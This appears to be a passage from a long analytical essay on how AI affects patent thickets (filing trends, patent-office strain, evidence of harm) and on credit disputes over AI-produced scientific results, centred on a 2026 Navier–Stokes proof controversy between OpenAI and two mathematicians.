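Royalty stacking depends on the number of patent owners. A company with a thousand patents on its own product is one owner, so those patents don't stack royalties on each other. They do make the product harder to design around, which matters because a royalty cannot exceed what it would cost a manufacturer to replace the patented part. If each of the nine parts in the example had a substitute costing 0.02, the nine royalties would add up to at most 0.18. AI can therefore reduce the burden of a patent thicket by finding substitutes, or increase it by helping owners patent the substitutes first.

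### How AI could add to the thicket

An American patent attorney commonly charges around $10,000 to draft an application, which discourages companies from patenting minor variations. AI is cutting that cost. Current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta told a conference that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer AI-drafted patents to human ones, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. The Australian patent specialist Mark Summerfield writes in Patentology's *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025) that AI can turn a list of components into a plausible claim, but usually cannot supply the working detail that a valid patent needs unless an expert guides it. Both could easily be right, in which case drafting has become cheapest for companies that already employ patent lawyers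 and file a lot.

Summerfield expects those companies to put the most strain on patent offices. They could have a model write dozens of applications around one core invention, covering each change of material, order or use that a competitor might try. American law already allows much of this. An owner may patent obvious variations on its own earlier patent if it agrees that the later patent will expire at the same time. AbbVie obtained about 130 further patents around its arthritis drug Humira. The main patent expired in 2016, but cheaper copies reached American patients only in 2023, more than four years after Europeans could buy them. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected the argument that collecting so many patents broke competition law. AbbVie used human lawyers to do this for one of the best-selling drugs in history. Cheaper drafting could make the same strategy worthwhile for much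 smaller products.

Broad claims over molecules and materials lead more directly to overlapping patents. Chemists often claim a molecular skeleton with several positions and a list of options for each, and ten options at each of six positions cover a million molecules. A company used to have little idea which ones would work, but now a model can score them all and the applicant can claim the most promising group. American applications may also include "prophetic" examples, which describe experiments nobody has run, and a model can write these in bulk. *Amgen v. Sanofi* limits such broad claims, since the applicant still has to teach others to make everything in the claim.

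If several companies run similar models against the same protein, they will probably pick overlapping groups of molecules. None of them will know, because patent applications usually stay secret for 18 months, and companies in fast-moving fields can now invent a lot in that time. One company may end up with a patent on the broad group and another with a patent on one molecule in it that the first company never singled out. Anyone who wants to sell that molecule then needs rights under both patents.

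### What thins it out

Machines can also prevent patents, because their published output may count as prior art. In 2016 the artist and engineer Alexander Reben used a program to recombine text from existing patents into millions of invention descriptions, which he put online to stop anyone from patenting the inventions. Most were nonsense. In 2023 Google DeepMind released a much more useful set of about 380,000 crystal structures that its GNoME model predicted would be stable. Under American law, prior art depends on whether an invention was available to the public, not on who described it, though the patent office asked in 2024 whether AI-written documents should count.

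A publication can fail as prior art in two ways. First, if it names a compound but doesn't enable a skilled person to make it, someone else can still patent the compound. A predicted crystal, for example, comes with no instructions for making it. Second, the public may be unable to find the publication. In *In re Cronyn* (1989), the Federal Circuit refused to count three undergraduate theses as prior art because the college had indexed them only by author and title. Better AI makes both failures less likely, because a skilled person with a capable model needs less instruction, and a search tool that can interpret chemical descriptions can find one relevant line among millions. A machine-written publication could thus become a stronger barrier to patents as models improve. It would block useless patents but also useful ones, such as a patent that a drug company needs before it will pay for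 trials.

If courts come to treat more inventions as obvious because researchers have AI, thickets will shrink for that reason too. Cheaper searches for prior art could also help competitors challenge patents that examiners should have refused. Challengers would still have to pay lawyers and experts to argue the case, though, and in 2025 the American patent office began turning away many more requests to review issued patents. AI has not yet set off a wave of challenges in Japan, where challenging a new patent is fairly cheap. Companies there filed 9.4% fewer oppositions to patents in 2025 than the year before, according to Jones Day's *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026* (2026).

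Fees are a less precise tool. In January 2025 the American office doubled its charge for each claim beyond the twentieth, to $200. A large company that puts 120 claims in one application pays $20,000 for the extra hundred, on top of about $2,000 in basic fees. It can save $10,000 by splitting the claims into six applications, so a fee meant to discourage claims partly encourages more patents. Renewal fees are probably a stronger deterrent. At the 2025 rates a large company pays almost $14,500 to keep one American patent in force for its full term, so a thousand machine-drafted variants would cost over $14 million to maintain. The office cannot react quickly if the fees turn out to be too low, because a change generally takes about two years, its former director David Kappos told Congress (*Written Testimony of David J. Kappos*, 2026).

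### Have the applications arrived?

Worldwide patent applications rose 4.9% in 2024, the fifth straight year of growth, according to *World Intellectual Property Indicators* (2025) from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The table below gives counts for 2025. The American figure comes from *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026), by the patent data company IFI CLAIMS, and the Japanese figures come from the Japan Patent Office's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026). WIPO's *International Patent Applications Rose in 2025* (2026) covers the applications that companies use to seek protection in many countries at once, and Saiganak's *EPO Technology Dashboard 2025 Released* summarises the European Patent Office's count. The Australian figures are Summerfield's.

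| Place | Applications | Number | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2025 | Lowest since 2019 | −9% |
| Japan | 2025 | 358,313 | +16.8% |
| Europe | 2025 | Over 200,000 | +1.4% |
| International | 2025 | 275,900 | +0.7% |
| Australia, full applications | January–October 2025 | 22,420 | −9.5% |
| Australia, self-filed provisional applications | January–October 2025 | 2,563 | +174% on the five-year average |

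The fall in US patent applications, after seven years of growth, is the strongest evidence that the flood has not started. IFI CLAIMS suggested that companies might be relying more on secrecy, copying IBM's decision to file more selectively, or still feeling the effects of Covid, but it had no evidence for any of these explanations. It also didn't make clear whether it had counted filings or publications. If it counted publications, much of the fall reflects companies' decisions not to file in 2023 or 2024, when AI tools were much weaker.

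Japan's patent applications rose in 2025, but December accounts for the whole increase. Applicants filed 82,188 applications that month, 168.9% more than in December 2024. In the other eleven months they filed about 276,000, almost exactly the same as a year earlier. From January to March 2026 the Japan Patent Office counted 77,718 applications, up only 0.3%. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on how institutions can cope with machine-written submissions, reports that the Japanese trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. That is plausible, since no ordinary cause would nearly triple a country's filings for one month, but the official statistics don't show who filed or how. Summerfield cites reports that SoftBank, the Japanese technology group, had been filing about five times as many applications as second-placed Canon, probably with help from AI. By WIPO's count, SoftBank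 also leads the world in generative AI patents, with nearly 3,000 inventions published in 2024 and 2025. If one company filed most of the extra applications in December, the number of patent owners barely changed.

Filing in Japan costs 14,000 yen, less than $100. Examination costs about ten times as much, and applicants have three years to request it. Requests fell 0.8% in 2025 and fell again in early 2026, so the December applications have not reached examiners in large numbers and may never do so. The office will still publish most of them around mid-2027 unless the applicants withdraw them first, and they will then be prior art against everyone else. That could be enough for a company that mainly wants to stop rivals from patenting in its field.

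The link to AI is much stronger in Australia. A provisional application there is a cheap placeholder that fixes a priority date and lapses unless the applicant files a full application within a year. The patent office doesn't examine it. People without an attorney filed 993 in the first ten months of 2024 and 2,563 in the same months of 2025. In 2025 they filed more than attorneys did, for the first time in the 30 years that Summerfield checked. About 1,470 of the applicants had not appeared on any application since 2010. One person filed 48, and the most prolific individuals tended to file across AI, quantum devices, security and energy. Summerfield could think of no plausible explanation except cheap generative AI, and it is hard to think of another. He couldn't tell whether people were using it to write up their own inventions or to invent.

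The thicket in Australia has probably not grown, however. Summerfield found in 2017 that more than 90% of self-filed provisional applications went no further. At that rate, about 250 of the new ones will proceed, while the number of full applications fell by more than 2,300. A thicket consists of granted patents, and those are not increasing elsewhere either. The American office granted 323,272 in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2024, and Japan registered 7.7% fewer. Because examination takes years, most of these grants come from applications written before capable drafting tools were available, and the effect of AI on grants could not appear before about 2027.

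### Strain at the American patent office

Less careful examination can make patent thickets worse even if the number of applications doesn't rise. GAO, the congressional audit office, found a risk of this in its November 2026 report, *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*. The backlog of applications awaiting a first decision fell from a peak of about 838,000 in January 2025 to about 756,000 by August 2026. That April, the USPTO announced that it was issuing more first decisions in the fiscal year than it was receiving new applications, for the first time in nearly a decade. It did this by requiring examiners to review more applications, cutting their training and giving them more AI search tools.

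The share of patent examiners who quit each year rose from 2.9% in the 2020 fiscal year to 7.6% in 2025, and had not fallen by August 2026. GAO calculated that unless more examiners stay, the patent office is unlikely to reach its target of fewer than 599,000 waiting applications before 2031. The examiners' union and former officials told GAO that the heavier workload could keep people leaving and reduce the quality of examination. Both groups have a stake in the matter, and GAO did not measure a fall in quality.

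Meanwhile the average wait for a final decision had grown by 11% since January 2025. One reason may be that an application leaves the official backlog when the examiner first responds, usually with a rejection. The applicant can argue against it, and after a final rejection can pay for another round by filing a request for continued examination. These requests have "ballooned" in 2026, according to Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests*, partly because the office has been processing new applications faster. Some of the work has therefore moved from the official backlog to the queue for continued examination.

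Almost none of this can be attributed to AI. The backlog was last at its target level in 2020, and much of its growth came before companies had useful AI drafting tools. Examiners left after management decisions about quotas and training, although those decisions were a response to the backlog. The requests for continued examination result from faster first decisions. AI might explain a small part of the workload if it has made applications longer. In discussion groups for a 2025 GAO audit, nearly 50 examiners said that applications had become more complex and that they prioritize the number of applications they finish over the quality of their review. But GAO had found the same emphasis on output in 2016.

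Rushed examination produces worse patents. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman found that when promotions cut the hours American examiners were allowed for each application, the examiners searched less, granted more applications and approved weaker patents on average. If the office decided 500,000 applications a year and its grant rate rose by five percentage points, it would grant 25,000 more patents, an increase of about 8% over 2025. The extra patents would be those most likely to be invalid. GAO cites a study in which courts found about 40% of litigated patents invalid, though litigated patents may not be typical.

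Naito argues that in a flood of applications, a patent office can examine properly only while the number of applications multiplied by the hours each one needs stays below its examiners' available hours. If that workload grew 30% a year, doubling the number of examiners would absorb only 2.6 years of growth. The 30% is an assumption, and American filings have been shrinking. Naito would limit how much work an office accepts and score each application by things a clerk can count, since one with fifty claims and 120 pages takes far more work than one with three claims and ten pages. *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026) reports that Barry Schindler, the office's acting commissioner for patents, said giving examiners AI agents could shorten the review process to one year. Applicants will have agents too, and Summerfield worries about people who use AI to answer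 objections they haven't understood.

### How much harm have thickets done?

People buy more than a billion smartphones a year, though each phone uses patents from well over a hundred owners. With a hundred owners, the royalty formula puts sales at 2% of what a single monopolist would sell. In 2014 three lawyers, one of them at Intel, added up the royalties that patent owners were publicly asking for and got more than $120 on a $400 phone. Alexander Galetovic, Stephen Haber and Lew Zaretzki later estimated that phone makers paid about 3.4% of the price of phones in 2016. Cournot's model assumes that each owner sets a price once, without talking to the others. In practice, big companies swap licences instead of paying and deal with each other every year, and many owners never ask for anything.

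Evidence for an anticommons in medical research is also thin. John Walsh, Ashish Arora and Wesley Cohen interviewed about 70 people in the field in the early 2000s and found that patents had stopped hardly any projects. Researchers took licences, found other methods, or went ahead without permission. In a survey that Walsh and Cohen published with Charlene Cho in 2005, about 1% of academic scientists had delayed a project by more than a month because of someone else's patent, and none had abandoned a project. Few of them checked for patents. Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams later compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones, and found no significant difference in how much research or product development followed.

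Other studies do find harm in particular industries. The Federal Circuit assigns judges to cases at random, and some judges strike down patents more often than others, so Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman could treat invalidation almost as an experiment. After the court invalidated a patent, later inventors cited it about 50% more on average. The increase was in computing, electronics and medical instruments, with no clear effect in drugs or chemicals, and came mostly from small companies building on large companies' patents. Bronwyn Hall, Christian Helmers and Georg von Graevenitz measured patent thickets by counting groups of three companies that each held patents blocking the other two. British companies were less likely to start patenting in a technology where such groups were common. These results don't contradict the reassuring ones, which covered scientists and phone makers already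 in the field and so would have missed companies that stayed out.

Much of the reassurance also depends on patents being laborious to enforce. Mark Lemley has argued that whole industries get by through ignoring patents, which works because owners seldom notice infringement or find it worth a lawsuit. If a model can read every product manual and published method, match them against an owner's claims and draft the demand letters overnight, even an old patent thicket could start to cost money without any new patents. Small companies and university laboratories with no patents to trade in return would suffer most.

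## Who gets the credit when an AI produces a scientific result?

Academic scientists work mainly for credit, and under the priority rule a rival publishing first can hurt them more than any patent thicket. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Twelve hours earlier, two mathematicians had published closely related results, which they had reached partly with OpenAI's products. Both sides agree about who published which theorem first, but they disagree about how OpenAI came to be working on that problem, by that method, in that week.

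### What the two groups proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∆*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* measures viscosity and *f* is any outside force, such as a propeller. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. Solving any of four versions wins the prize. Versions A and B require a proof that flows with no outside force stay smooth. Versions C and D require a blowup and allow an outside force, as long as the force is smooth. Setting *ν* to zero gives the Euler equations, for which a blowup is easier to produce because there is no friction to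 calm the flow.

Most specialists searched for blowups with computer simulations. In his 2021 doctoral thesis under Diego Córdoba in Madrid, Luis Martínez-Zoroa instead stacked infinitely many layers of smooth flow so that together they blew up. By 2023 the two had done this for a version of the Euler equations. However, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that although each layer needed only a smooth force, the forces added up to a rough one, which the prize rules do not allow.

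Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic removed that flaw for the Euler equations in August 2026, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. They had a formal proof by 22 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI's agents removed it for Navier–Stokes and also found a blowup of the Euler equations with no outside force. Alpöge later proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

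### The first week of September

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They had begun training a much stronger internal model four days earlier, and decided to try it on all the open prize problems and some easier questions. Different groups of agents worked on different versions of each problem, including all four versions of Navier–Stokes. When nearly 100 agents settled the unforced Euler question in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They also used Codex to share each group's best ideas with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra needed 17 more hours to write and check a formal proof.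 Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who dealt with the two mathematicians, put the computing cost at several million dollars.

Buckmaster gives a different account of the same week. He heard that people were crediting Anthropic with solving a major open problem, and on 3 September he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI to explain that his work with Alpöge was a private collaboration and that they would post it shortly. OpenAI asked for details and then for a call. On 6 September Bubeck told him that an internal model had proved a forced blowup for Navier–Stokes. Bubeck had already told Alpöge that the proof took "very little human input". Buckmaster says he learned during the call that a whole team had worked on the problem, starting with the unforced version. The word "forced" alarmed him, because hardly anyone else was trying that route and he doubted that a model would reach it in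 a few days from the problem statement alone. He asked whether the model had trained on his Codex sessions, which contained the pair's drafts. OpenAI told him that it had not looked up user data, but he says he got no answer about training.

They also disagree about what OpenAI offered. Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author, and asked why Buckmaster would ruin his career by going public. In TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says he never wanted Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster might be lead author on a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and he thought it wrong for an Anthropic employee to be an author of that version. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career, but says he made it in response to a threat to take unfounded accusations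 to the press and withdrew it at once. No outsider has checked either man's account of the calls.

The pair published just before midnight on 7 September, weeks before they had meant to, and OpenAI followed the next morning.

### What each side conceded

OpenAI conceded that the rumour had prompted its effort, that Buckmaster and Alpöge had priority on the forced Euler result, and that it would not claim the prize. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Euler proof used quite different means from the pair's, while its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. On Tuesday OpenAI thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*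 reports that on Wednesday evening OpenAI told the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the past two months could not possibly have influenced the system. That statement covers the August breakthrough but not the earlier part of a project that had gone on for most of a year, and it mentions only Buckmaster, not Alpöge.

Buckmaster conceded that he and Alpöge had not solved Navier–Stokes, though they believed they had a blowup for an easier variant. He apologised for the Euler paper, which he called "AI slop". He said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone. He credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the idea for the whole approach and wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal for it.

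Two days after OpenAI's proof, the European Mathematical Society published its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026). The society called the proof a milestone and joined in celebrating it, but noted that it followed a strategy closely related to one from Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI had cited. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Martínez-Zoroa said it "would have been nice to do this ourselves" and that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

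The public evidence fits OpenAI's account at least as well as the suspicion that its model had learned from the pair's drafts. Two groups that read the same Spanish papers will tend to use the same method, so the resemblance between the Navier–Stokes proofs proves little. The forced versions are also in the official problem statement, and OpenAI says it gave them to some of its agents. The timing remains awkward. A rival who hears that somebody has solved a prize problem learns only that it can be solved, but one who hears that the solution used a force would also learn where to look. OpenAI could clear much of this up by releasing its agents' logs, which should record when the agents turned to the forced version and which papers they had opened by then. The pair could help by disclosing which OpenAI products and plans they had used.

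### A Yang–Mills proof and a new enzyme

OpenAI handled its next big results differently. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, from 26 October, describes three new sets of manuscripts as "raw research data" and says the company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for them. A committee under the physicist David Gross reviewed one result, which concerned Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force.

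Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, reported on 25 November that the computer had settled whether the formal proof was valid, but not whether it proved what OpenAI had announced. OpenAI's first test theorem was slightly too weak, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited". A formal proof does not prevent this, because it records which statements follow from which but does not record who thought of them.

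The committee had kept OpenAI's material private while they checked it, and other physicists objected. Gross and his colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, so that a result comes out together with an account of its flaws and the earlier work it draws on. But they accepted that a group should not set the policy it applies, and released everything they had, marked as unassessed.

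The other dispute, in biology, concerns a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found the system after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. CNN reported in October 2026 that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told the *New York Times* in September that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. Agents searching the same databases as the Copenhagen team could have found the system independently, but nobody outside Anthropic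 can yet tell whether they did.

### Ideas that lose their authors

The problem with the Yang–Mills proof is common when models do research. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model a little at a time as it processes text, without recording which document taught it which technique. A model can therefore use someone's idea correctly without a trace of its source. It can search the literature afterwards, but it doesn't always do this well. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, had thirty experts grade solutions for correctness, writing and attribution. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. A more elaborate system built on the same model had adequate citations in seven, but it cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone.

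Human researchers also stop citing the source of an idea once it becomes familiar enough, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation." That used to take decades and happened mostly to famous ideas, whose authors had already been rewarded. An AI model can use an idea from a 2021 thesis without citing it, when its author may not have been rewarded yet.

The priority rule can cope with this because the earlier work is public and dated, but someone has to find that work. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) says AI companies should search the literature for related ideas before they release a proof, and cite the papers that introduced those ideas even if the model found them independently. AGMAI is an independent advisory group of mathematicians, and it drew up its recommendations after more than 600 colleagues answered a survey. Under this recommendation,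 a company could not excuse a missing citation by showing that its model never saw the paper, which hardly anyone could check anyway.

When models write the citations, they can also invent references. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found one invented reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, up from one for every 2,828 in 2023. An invented reference is easier to catch than a missing one, because a program can check whether the cited paper exists.

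### Unpublished work in someone else's product

The priority rule does not help researchers who suspect that a company has learned from their unpublished work, because they have no publication date to point to. If the Copenhagen team had published nothing, Anthropic would get credit for the enzyme under the rule, regardless of how each side arrived at it.

Scientists already have to show unpublished work to potential rivals, such as the people who review their papers and grant applications. Journals and funders require these reviewers to keep the work confidential, and a reviewer who steals an idea risks suspicion because the journal knows who read what and when. Researchers who type a draft into a chatbot are protected only by the company's terms of service, which vary by product. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* notes that OpenAI does not by default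 train on what enterprise customers enter, and that people with personal accounts can opt out of training. An academic who pays for a subscription from a research grant may not know which terms apply.

Even people who read the terms may not learn how a company uses their data. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, asks what companies mean when they write that they use data "to improve model performance". The phrase could mean that engineers look at which requests fail, or that the text itself goes into training, where a later model might pick up a half-finished proof. In its denials, OpenAI distinguished between whether anybody looked at the drafts and whether the model trained on them. Only OpenAI holds the records that would answer both questions.

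The safest course is to run a model with downloadable weights on one's own computers, so that drafts are never sent to an outside company. First Proof tried such a model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for about $2,000, and all of its submissions contained major errors. For now, mathematicians who want the best help have to share their work with a company that may be interested in the same problem.

### When a rumour is enough

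Even if OpenAI's account is right in every detail and the company had only the rumour, the pair still lost the weeks they had planned to spend turning a barely readable machine-written proof into a proper paper. They published the work unfinished because a competitor might otherwise have overtaken them.

Rumours of a discovery have long helped rivals. In 1608 the Dutch spectacle-maker Hans Lipperhey applied for a patent on a device for seeing distant things as if they were near, and the authorities refused, partly because it was too easy to copy. Galileo heard about the device the following year and soon made his own, then a better one. Few people could have done that from a rumour. In computer security, Willison notes, people now worry that word of an undisclosed flaw is enough for someone to set agents looking for it, and he wonders whether the same is now true of mathematics. In the Navier–Stokes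 case, a rumour was very nearly enough, at least for a company with an unreleased model and a few million dollars to spend. Bubeck says none of his team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics.

The priority rule easily decides a case like this, and it allows a rival to start work because of gossip. Dasgupta and David defended the rule on the grounds that it rewards scientists for publishing quickly and in full. But if any hint of progress can bring in a much faster competitor, the sensible responses are to tell colleagues nothing or to publish before the work is fit to read. Buckmaster and Alpöge published too soon, and others will probably learn from them to say nothing.

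A cryptographic hash, a modern version of Galileo's anagram, would have done little to help Buckmaster and Alpöge. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Nobody can work back from the string to the file, but anyone who later receives the file can recompute the string and check that it matches. Posting the hash of their formal proof on 22 August, and the proof itself when the paper was ready, would have shown that they had the Euler result by that date. But OpenAI never disputed this, and a hash would not have kept OpenAI from publishing first. Giving priority to the earliest hash would reward people for keeping results to themselves, which the priority rule exists to prevent. Announcing which theorem the hash stood for would also tell rivals that the problem had an answer within reach.

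AGMAI wants companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that nobody else can use. It doesn't expect them to, so it also asks that each release document how the company came to work on that problem, how it chose its problems, and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve. A company that had acted on a rumour would have to say so. OpenAI's admission that it had done this was embarrassing, which is some evidence that the requirement would have an effect. The requirement would not help a team that had already rushed to publish.

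### Who may sign the paper

Patent law looks for the person who conceived the invention. Journals are at least as interested in who will answer for the paper. The rules that most medical journals follow, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, set four conditions for authorship, and an author must meet all of them:

1. a substantial contribution to the design of the work or to its data and their interpretation
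2. drafting the paper or revising it critically
3. approving the final version
4. agreeing to be accountable for the work

A capable model can contribute to research and help write the paper, but it cannot agree to be accountable, since nobody can discipline it or ask it years later to explain an error. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors therefore told journals not to list chatbots as authors and to require human authors to disclose how they had used them. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors, took the same view. *Nature* refused to accept language models as authors, and *Science* at first banned AI-written text, then allowed it with disclosure. The preprint server arXiv also told authors not to list AI tools as authors, and held people responsible for everything in their papers, however they had produced it. The machine-learning conference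 ICLR required authors to disclose any use of language models in papers for its 2026 meeting. Agents4Science, an experimental conference that Stanford researchers organised in 2025, was a deliberate exception. It asked for an AI system as first author and also used AI reviewers.

AI companies have started to take author credit for their models' work. In February 2026 four physicists published a result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, after GPT-5.2 Pro had suggested its key formula. OpenAI listed its executive Kevin Weil as a fifth author "on behalf of OpenAI". The Navier–Stokes paper names OpenAI itself as its author. A company can be held to account, and large physics collaborations have long published under a collective name. But the members of such a collaboration together understand their experiment. Mathematicians expect an author to understand the argument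 as well as check it, and a formal proof only does the checking.

Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. On 11 September, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, who believe that the goals of AI companies have diverged from those of mathematicians. More than 7,000 people had signed it within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the objections will not age well. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that no one person fully absorbs the proof of the classification of finite simple groups either, which took decades and fills thousands of pages. This comparison supports him less than he thinks, because every page of that proof had an author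 who understood it when it appeared. AGMAI would have companies treat a result that nobody yet understands as unfinished and pay for the work of understanding it, with independent bodies deciding where the money goes.

The old rules also cast doubt on the offers that OpenAI made in September. Bubeck's first message to Alpöge promised him and Buckmaster "all the academic accolades" for Navier–Stokes, but discoverers can't transfer credit for a discovery to someone else. Journals forbid gift authorship, in which someone signs a paper without having earned it. Rewriting the proof would have been real work, and Buckmaster could properly have signed as the person who explained it, but not as the person who found it.

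### How people divide the credit

Experiments on how people judge work done with AI give authors good reason not to disclose its use. Castellacci and colleagues cite a finding that readers rated manuscripts 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they learned that AI had helped. Only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose such help. Castellacci and colleagues conclude that voluntary disclosure cannot work, because honest authors are penalised for it while everyone else benefits, and that disclosure has to be mandatory, standardised and verifiable.

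In 2025 Jin Kim and colleagues published ten studies, with more than 3,300 participants, in which people consistently offered less money to workers who had used AI, even when the quality of the work was the same. The participants thought those workers deserved less credit.

Jessica He, Stephanie Houde and Justin Weisz of IBM asked 155 office workers in 2025 how much credit a partner should get for various contributions to a piece of writing. The workers gave an AI less credit than a human for the same contribution. So someone who works with a model may lose credit for what the model did, while the model gets less than a human colleague would have. These findings come from separate experiments, so their sizes can't be added up, but they suggest that some of the credit goes to no one.

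The way people describe an AI's role also affects who gets credit. In 2020 Ziv Epstein and colleagues described an AI-made artwork to some participants as the product of a tool and to others as the work of an agent, which changed how participants divided credit and responsibility among the people involved. OpenAI wrote that its agents "arrived at their resolution". Buckmaster wrote that he and Alpöge had pushed a research programme forward with a great deal of help from language models. Both are fair descriptions of people steering models towards a proof, but they may lead readers to credit different parties.

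None of these experiments tested how scientists would divide the credit for a discovery among the person who had the original idea, the people who ran the model and the company that built it, which is the question in all three disputes.

### Recording who did what

Many journals already print contribution statements, often using a standard list of 14 roles such as "conceptualization" and "formal analysis". The obvious reform is to include AI systems in these statements without making them authors. AGMAI's version for mathematics would add the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. A simple statement for the Navier–Stokes proof might look like this.

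| Contribution | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Stated the problem, including the forced versions | Fefferman, for the Clay Mathematics Institute |
| Suggested the strategy | Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng |
| Chose the problem, divided up the agents and shared ideas between groups | OpenAI's staff, partly using Codex |
| Found the blowup with a smooth force | About 10,000 agents running an unreleased OpenAI model |
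| Wrote the formal proof | GPT-6 Astra |

The contribution statement is fairer than a single name at the top of a paper. However, it does not name Buckmaster and Alpöge, although a rumour about their work prompted the attempt. Contribution statements also list who did each part but not how much each part was worth, which a prize committee would want to know.

Some researchers want machines to work out who gets credit. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) propose an economy in which AI agents and human scientists trade data, ideas and laboratory time. Long chains of agents from different institutions would share the work, so the economy would need a way to price and credit each contribution. They suggest that agents may need smart contracts (agreements that software carries out automatically) and reputations that anyone can verify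 cryptographically. Human scientists handle much of this through trust and conversation, which Tomašev and colleagues doubt can keep up with agents.

The papers an agent opens during a task are easy to track because a log can record them, so a system could cite or pay everyone whose work its agents had read. Ideas absorbed in training are much harder to trace. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds passages in a model's output that match its training text word for word, so it can miss an idea that a proof expresses in different words. Influence functions, a statistical method, estimate how a model's output would change if a given document had carried more or less weight in training. They require a lot of computation for large models, and the answers are approximate.

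Better measurement would still leave the question of what to measure. Economists often divide a joint product by the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could have joined. Take two parties, the strategy papers and OpenAI's system. Assume that the papers alone yield no proof, that the two together certainly yield one, and that the system alone would have found one with probability *q*. If the papers come first they add nothing, and if they come second they add 1 − *q*, so their share is

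(1 − *q*)/2

One way to share credit is by how much the AI system needed earlier papers. If it could not have produced the result without them, their authors get half the credit. If it had a 90% chance of succeeding alone, they get 5%. Their share shrinks as models get stronger, although they did the same work years before the model existed. The priority rule instead credits whoever was first, regardless of what a later machine could have done, and AGMAI applies the same principle when it demands that companies cite ideas their models rediscovered. Anyone who builds an automatic system for sharing credit will have to choose between rewarding priority and rewarding how much the model needed the earlier work.

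Micro-royalties would use this tracking to pay authors a small amount each time an AI system used their research. Suppose a company set aside 1% of the cost of a $5 million run and divided it equally among the 500 documents its agents had used. Each document's author would receive $100, which is too little to motivate anyone to spend years developing a strategy. Paying more for important papers would require measuring how much each one contributed, which nobody can yet do. Equal payments would also reward people for splitting one paper into ten, or for having a model write a thousand papers that agents were likely to open. No one can own a theorem, so a company that used one without paying would break no law. Unless governments created a new right over ideas, the royalties would depend on agreements with the AI companies, which would also hold the logs used to calculate what they owed.

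## Can prizes, publications and hiring still pick out human achievement?

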